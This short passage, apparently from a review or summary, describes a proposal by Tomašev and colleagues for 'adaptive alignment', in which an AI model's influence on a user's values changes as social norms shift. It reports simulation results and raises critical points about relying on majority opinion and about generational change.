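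They propose replacing the snapshot with *adaptive alignment*. An assistant would influence its user less when her values were far from those that suited her surroundings, and return to its normal level of influence once she had caught up. It would also update its picture of her faster during this time, because otherwise it would later pull her back towards her old values. In a simulation where norms changed suddenly, this let users adapt, while a strong fixed influence kept them close to their old values.

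To do this, the assistant would need to know which values suit the user's surroundings. Tomašev and colleagues admit that developers would have to rely on indirect signals. If majority opinion were the signal, an assistant would treat a dissenter's principles as a failure to adapt. The simulation also leaves out people dying and coming of age, so it can't show how much weight an assistant should give to the people who supplied its training data when it serves those who were too young to take part.
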